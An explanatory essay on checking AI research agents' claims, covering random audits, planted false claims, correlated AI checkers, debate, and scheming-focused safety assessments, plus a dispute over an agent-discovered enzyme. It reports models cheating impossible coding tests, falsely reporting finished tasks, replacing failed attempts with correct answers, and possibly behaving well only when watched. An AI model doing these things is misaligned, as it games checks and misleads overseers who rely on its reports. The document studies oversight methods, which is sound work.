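Published papers rarely include anything like this. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental-science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which decisions it had influenced. *Disclosure is not documentation* notes that a brief statement about AI use can satisfy a journal's policy without documenting how the researchers worked.

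In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) doubts that journals can enforce disclosure requirements, since dishonest authors can leave the box unchecked and only honest ones have to explain themselves. Turner also argues that a disclosure doesn't help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions. Both objections apply to a decision record that an agent writes about itself if nobody checks it against anything else.

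In the proposed procedure, the computing system would timestamp each entry in the agent's decision record. The overseer could compare the record with the log to see which alternatives the agent had considered and whether it had seen results before choosing. The agent's reasons would stay sealed with the rest of the explanation, because an agent can write a good reason for almost any choice. Nobody has yet tested whether decision records reduce false findings, so this is one of the weaker parts of the proposal.

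### Random audits

An overseer who can't apply the full procedure to every report can apply it to a random sample. The overseer should draw the sample after the agent has submitted its reports, so that the agent can't take extra care with the ones that will be checked.

If 5% of reports are faulty, an overseer who audits 45 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty report, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. If only 1% are faulty, the same chance requires about 230 audits.

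The figure of 45 audits assumes that an audit always detects a fault. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, which had the logs and code, found 78% of faulty projects. At that rate, the overseer would need 58 audits. The auditor also flagged 30% of sound projects, so about 17 of the 58 audits would raise a false alarm, and someone would have to run the code to find out which alarms were false.

Audits reveal that a problem exists but do little to remove it. If 50 of 1,000 reports are faulty, 45 audits would find about two of them on average and leave the other 48. An overseer who finds even one should look for the same fault in the rest.

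### Planting false claims

Random audits measure the agent's error rate. To measure their own, overseers need claims whose truth they don't know but somebody else does.

In the example, a colleague could prepare 100 false claims and 100 true ones. Some of the false claims would involve training methods that do nothing, and others would involve leaked test questions or a scoring script that skips late answers. The agent would prepare every claim as if it were true, and the colleague would add them to the normal queue. Suppose the overseer accepts 90 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 90/8, or about 11, which would raise belief in a claim from 30% to 83%. The estimate is rough, because accepting 8 out of 100 false claims is compatible with an underlying rate of about 3.5% to 15%. If the 90% is right, the likelihood ratio could be between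 about 6 and 26.

The mix of faults also matters. Wei and colleagues' full standard rejected all 150 flawed claims, but only three of those claims involved an effect that failed to replicate. An overseer who wrongly accepted half of such claims would still have a one-in-eight chance of rejecting all three.

Gravitational-wave researchers have planted fake signals in their own data. Around 2010, before anyone had directly detected these ripples in space, a few people secretly moved the mirrors in the LIGO and Virgo detectors to imitate a signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the analysts found no instrumental or environmental cause and estimated that noise would produce a signal like it less than once in 7,000 years. According to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!*, the collaboration had approved a paper announcing the discovery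 before its management revealed that the signal was fake.

The analysts hadn't done anything wrong, since the signal was built to look real. The exercise tested whether they would recognise a true signal. An overseer likewise needs to plant true claims as well as false ones, because a procedure that rejects everything would pass a test that used only false claims.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which a fake signal fell in a period of high seismic activity at one detector. A data-quality rule excluded that period, so the signal didn't appear in the main list of events. The organisers revealed the details before the analysts had searched the excluded data, so the follow-up for such signals never had a blind test. An overseer should reveal which claims were planted only after every stage is complete,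 but before anyone acts on an accepted claim.

The overseers also must not be able to find out early which claims were planted. A LIGO technical note describes the project's injections as "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find evidence of them. An AI reviewer with access to the file system might come across the list of planted claims by accident.

### Cost and lost flexibility

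The extra work is modest when the research consists of running software. Confirming one method takes 2,000 answers and a few training runs, while testing all 20 would take at least 21,000 answers, even if the old model were measured only once. The overseer has to read one claim, one rule and one scoring script. But in biology and chemistry, a final test can take months. Google DeepMind points out that agents have made ideas easy to produce while testing is still slow, because cells need time to grow and reactions to finish.

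When a test is that expensive, someone other than the overseer could read the explanations and drop the implausible claims before testing. With the invented figures from the earlier example, this would remove 20% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. That person could not approve a claim, so each claim would still have to pass a test to be accepted.

A frozen plan might also make an agent miss something unexpected, or force the overseer to run an analysis that no longer makes sense, which is a reason to freeze only the confirming stage. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that researchers can still report a surprise if they label it as exploratory and test it separately. It also allows planned changes, such as a registered rule to use harder questions if a pilot gives accuracy above 90%.

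Particle physicists have another solution, which *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) calls partial blinding. They look at a small part of the data, use it to tune the analysis, and exclude it from the final result. In the example, the overseer could release 100 of the new questions to find problems such as ambiguous wording, then run the test on the other 900.

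An agent can also revise a claim after it fails. Wei and colleagues' system withheld a claim that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain are larger in older people, because the analysis hadn't adjusted for the version of the software that processed the scans. After learning the reason, the agent proposed three revisions. The system rejected one that changed the group of people studied. The other two adjusted for the software version and passed every check, and data that the agent hadn't used then supported them. The researchers also tried 10,716 revisions of the deliberately flawed claims, and none passed.

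### Checkers with the same blind spots

Several AI checkers may give an overseer less protection than expected if they tend to miss the same faults. Three checkers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same faults.

One rival system that Wei and colleagues tested was a panel of three reviewers (a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and a methodology expert) that accepted a claim only if all three supported it. All three were GPT-5.5 with different instructions. The panel accepted 23% of the flawed claims overall, and at least 79% of those in which the groups came from different scanning sites. Giving the model three roles did not prevent this error. When the researchers also required claims to pass their fixed checks, the panel accepted no flawed claims and still accepted every literature-supported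 claim it had accepted before.

Checkers from different companies might share fewer blind spots, but they may have learned from much of the same text. The overseer can measure the overlap in their blind spots by counting how many false planted claims get past every checker. Fixed rules avoid a model's lapses of judgement, but they have gaps too. Wei and colleagues' rule for differences between groups covers the scanning site, the scanner, its magnetic field strength and the processing software. A difference that nobody measured would pass. Planted claims are unlikely to expose such a gap, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of.

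## Claims that no run or hidden test can settle

Suppose the training method in the running example passes every step of the procedure, and the rate of false answers on new questions falls from 20% to 14%. The overseer has then learned only that the retrained model gives fewer false answers than the old one on questions like these, scored by this rule.

The company probably wanted to know more. It may want a model that doesn't mislead people, and a model can mislead people using only true statements. It may want to use the method on a larger model, though one of the methods from Anthropic's April trial made no measurable difference in production training. It may want to combine the result with a dozen others to decide whether a model is safe to release. Before publishing, it has to decide whether the method is new and important. Adding another thousand test questions would make the 14% figure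 more precise but wouldn't resolve any of these issues.

### Tasks on which human judgement goes wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that judgements of this kind could cause a leading plan for making very capable AI safe to fail. Under the plan, each generation of research agents works with people to study the next generation and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them.

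Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could produce a compelling assessment that is wrong, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. They set aside cases where the plan fails because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next generation safe and everyone knows it.

Their argument depends on the kind of task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear criterion of success. Reasonable experts may disagree about the answer to a fuzzy task, which lacks such a criterion. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down an exact rule for deciding. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. An overseer could average out random errors by asking more reviewers, but that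 doesn't work if the reviewers all lean the same way.

A safety assessment involves at least two such tasks. The first is measurement, which has to be indirect because nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about how the advanced AI would behave in that position. The second is combining results, which can go wrong even when every result is correct.

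In most of science, later work exposes bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to give up the idea. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

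Human safety researchers face the same fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more hidden errors from agents than from people. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Optimisation pressure has the most direct support. If developers train agents on human approval, training removes only the errors that reviewers catch. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, readers approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained this way, though critics dispute whether ordinary training would have this effect.

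Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model can read the name. Some of these mistakes are obvious, though, such as the script in the 936-agent study that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Agents' errors are likely to be correlated because copies of a model share their training. Gao and Xiao's experiment supports this, since all 50 agents running one model chose the same statistic.

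An assessment that draws on thousands of agent-written papers can contain more hidden overlaps than one that draws on thirty, and its reviewers have less time for each paper.

Finally, a safety argument for a far more capable AI may use concepts that people can't follow. This is speculative. Mathematicians already accept a proof that nobody yet understands when a small program has checked every step, but no such program exists to check the claim that a model is safe.

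Errors could also spread if agents start to invent the measures they optimise, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures on how current models handle impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents misreport their work under pressure, but not that reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

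### Is human research a fair baseline?

Showing that agents' errors are harder to spot than human ones would require measuring both, which Bowkis and colleagues don't do. Human errors can be hard to spot too, since journal referees missed most planted errors. Standard psychology articles also supported more of their hypotheses than honest testing could plausibly produce. Human researchers write to please reviewers and funders, so the optimisation pressure on them differs from that on agents only in degree.

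An overseer can also log an agent's every run, erase its memory and restart it, or plant hundreds of false claims, all of which are impractical with people. On crisp tasks, these methods could leave agents' research with fewer hidden errors than human research. They help much less on fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty, which an overseer could not learn even by rerunning an agent 500 times.

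The human error rate matters for deciding who should do the research, but less for deciding whether to trust an assessment. If people and agents are equally likely to be wrong about whether a model is safe, both may be too unreliable for that decision.

A more important premise is that companies get no useful warning from mistakes about safety. They do learn from the failures of current models, where a bad intention is often visible in the model's written reasoning or its actions. If dangerous behaviour develops gradually, companies will get some warning from each generation about the next. But they would get none from a model that behaves well whenever it might be observed. The argument is much more worrying in the second case, and nobody knows which will happen.

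### Five results that share a flaw

In the second fuzzy task, combining results, the conclusion depends on whether the studies are independent. Suppose five studies all favour a claim, and each is of a kind that always favours a true claim and favours a false one a quarter of the time, giving it a likelihood ratio of 4. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise an overseer's belief in the claim from 30% to 99.8%. If all five rely on the same flawed honesty test, then whenever one favours a false claim, they all do. Their combined ratio is then only 4, which raises belief to 63%.

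Real evidence is usually somewhere in between. Suppose that when a claim is false, there is a 5% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes them all favour it, and that they otherwise err independently. Each study alone still has a ratio of 4. But all five will favour a false claim slightly more than 5% of the time, so their combined ratio is just under 20.

| Chance of a shared flaw, if the claim is false | Ratio from 5 studies | Belief, starting from 30% | Ratio from 10 studies | Belief, starting from 30% |
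|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 99.8% | 1,048,576 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 92 | 98% | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 20 | 89% | 20 | 90% |
| Studies always err together | 4 | 63% | 4 | 63% |

If there is a 5% chance that studies of the same kind share a flaw, adding more of them can't raise their combined ratio above 20. A study without that flaw would double the combined ratio, even if its own ratio were only 2.

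The overseer has to estimate the 5%, which is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. An overseer can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but may not notice an assumption that the whole field makes. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

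They discuss several ways to reduce the problem. Researchers could map the dependencies in a network of probabilities, as some safety engineers propose. An agent could pick a few key papers, but the overseer would then have to trust its choice. Or an agent could carry out a few new studies meant to capture what a large body of work had found. The overseer could score these studies by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but if the whole body of work shared a flaw, the studies that best reproduced its conclusions would probably reproduce the flaw too.

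### Experiments designed to refute the claim

Finding a shared flaw usually requires looking for it deliberately. Fa and Culjak (2026) propose in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly search for ways a claim could fail, and that a result should count as complete only when it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers have long known that they should try to refute their own results, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. An agent can attempt a refutation about as easily as it can produce the original analysis.

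In a small demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent reported that people with 10 more units of vitamin D in their blood scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no difference (p = 0.855).

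The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27, so a difference of 0.045 points hardly matters even if it is real. Neither analysis could show that vitamin D prevents depression, because healthier people may spend more time in the sun. To test whether it does, researchers would have to randomly choose who gets vitamin D.

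Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, from Huang and colleagues (2025), as evidence that agents can already do some of this work. POPPER works out what should follow if a hypothesis is true and tests those consequences one after another. It converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each e-value remains valid given the earlier results, the agent can multiply them and stop testing at any point, because the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if there is no effect. In a comparison, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians, and much faster.

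The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. POPPER analyses existing databases, so a bias in the data can affect every test it runs. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments that distinguish between rival explanations. In the running example, a critic might suspect that the retrained model gives fewer false answers only because it has become vaguer. The overseer could ask both models new questions that require an exact name or date. If the critic is right, the improvement should disappear.

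The overseer should give this job to a separate agent that is rewarded for refuting the claim, since an agent defending its own result could choose attacks it expects the result to survive. Fa and Culjak argue for their standard but haven't tested whether it reduces false findings.

Testing can also be slow, expensive or dangerous. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The most informative experiment on the safety of advanced AI would give a model a real chance to do harm, so nobody should run it.

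### Debate between AI systems

Another approach lets the overseer hear arguments but arranges them so that the truth has an advantage. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Each debater tries to expose the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may need to check only that step.

Experiments with debate on reading comprehension questions are fairly encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people who had read a story argued about it before judges who could see only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing one expert who argued for the right answer half the time. If judges were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, those figures give likelihood ratios of 5.3 and 2.8. *Debating with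 More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing.

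In these experiments the debaters knew something the judge didn't, and could prove it with a quotation. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. An overseer who hasn't read an agent's log is in a similar position to a judge who hasn't read the story. A second agent could quote the log entries for the eight failed training methods, and the overseer could look them up. But no quotation can settle whether a test measures what the company cares about.

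A dishonest debater can also hide an error in a long argument. Suppose an AI defends a false claim in 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may know the conclusion is false but not be able to find the bad step. A judge who checks one step at random will pick a sound one 99.9% of the time. A long argument for a true claim would look much the same. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

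*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. In this form of debate, one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. This mathematical result doesn't establish how people would judge real research.

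A paper by Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, raises two further objections. First, breaking up a safety assessment leaves pieces that still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new model. Breaking it up still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true. Second, debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that may share a flaw. If they do, a judge could get every piece right and still reach 1,024 by multiplying them when the answer should be 20.

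### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train agents on tasks with known answers and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks without them. Some people expect this to happen as developers train models on a wider range of checkable tasks. Models already write well, for instance, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably tell good writing from bad, which makes writing easy to supervise and therefore weak evidence about tasks where human judgement goes wrong.

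The alternative is to train the agent on a substitute task that developers can score. For example, an agent may have to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily score such a design, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To predict them well, the agent might have to learn what makes models honest. Or it might learn only how models behave on those tests, and if the tests are poor measures of honesty, its training will be poor too. Developers can't find out what it learned by checking its designs, because if they could do that reliably, they wouldn't have needed the substitute task.

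The evidence so far gives some reason for caution. In Anthropic's August trial, methods that agents had tuned to one jailbreak benchmark hardly improved results on the others. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents that did excellent engineering still drew conclusions their results didn't support.

Researchers can test the idea on tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The experts' answers would show whether an agent trained on easier tasks had learned good judgement, and whether debate or some other method helped the non-experts. Testers could also use studies finished after the agent's training data ends, so that they have the outcome and the agent doesn't. Neither test would cover questions that nobody can yet answer, but a method that failed these tests would be a poor choice for harder questions.

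### Who found the viral DNA pattern first?

Whether a finding is new depends on what other people already know, so rerunning the code can't settle it. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, September 23, 2026) reports that the company's agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence adapted for gene editing.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and narrowed them down to 20 systems for people to read about. One of these, which Anthropic calls ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.

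Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. It hadn't published this but had shared unpublished work with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thinks it more likely that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than the announcement suggests.

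Anthropic's announcement contains several claims, and each needs a different check. Anyone with the sequences can confirm that the repeats exist. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), also reports laboratory tests in which the repeats produced separate RNA molecules when the virus infected a bacterium.

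An outsider would need the prompts and the full log to judge how much of the work was Claude's. Yoon and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If so, Claude could have spotted the pattern without having seen the Copenhagen drafts, though this doesn't prove that it hadn't seen them. Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which its authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

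Novelty is harder to check. A literature search can find an earlier publication, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a discovery is new. Suppose that half of all rediscoveries repeat published work and half repeat unpublished work, and that a search finds the published work 90% of the time. The search will then come up empty for 55% of rediscoveries. It will come up empty for every new discovery, so an empty search favors novelty by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Specialists may also know of unpublished work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

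Dated evidence would help more. If the Copenhagen team had deposited a hash of its drafts with an outside archive, it could now prove that it had the finding by that date without having published it. An independent biologist could still compare the drafts with Anthropic's report, which according to Recul nobody outside has been able to do. Someone would also have to search Claude's training data for the drafts. Until then, an overseer could let the agent claim that it found no published description, but not that it was first.

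Nobody can yet say how important ART is, because its function is unknown. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, cites a biologist's widely shared objection that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Researchers in Japan described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.
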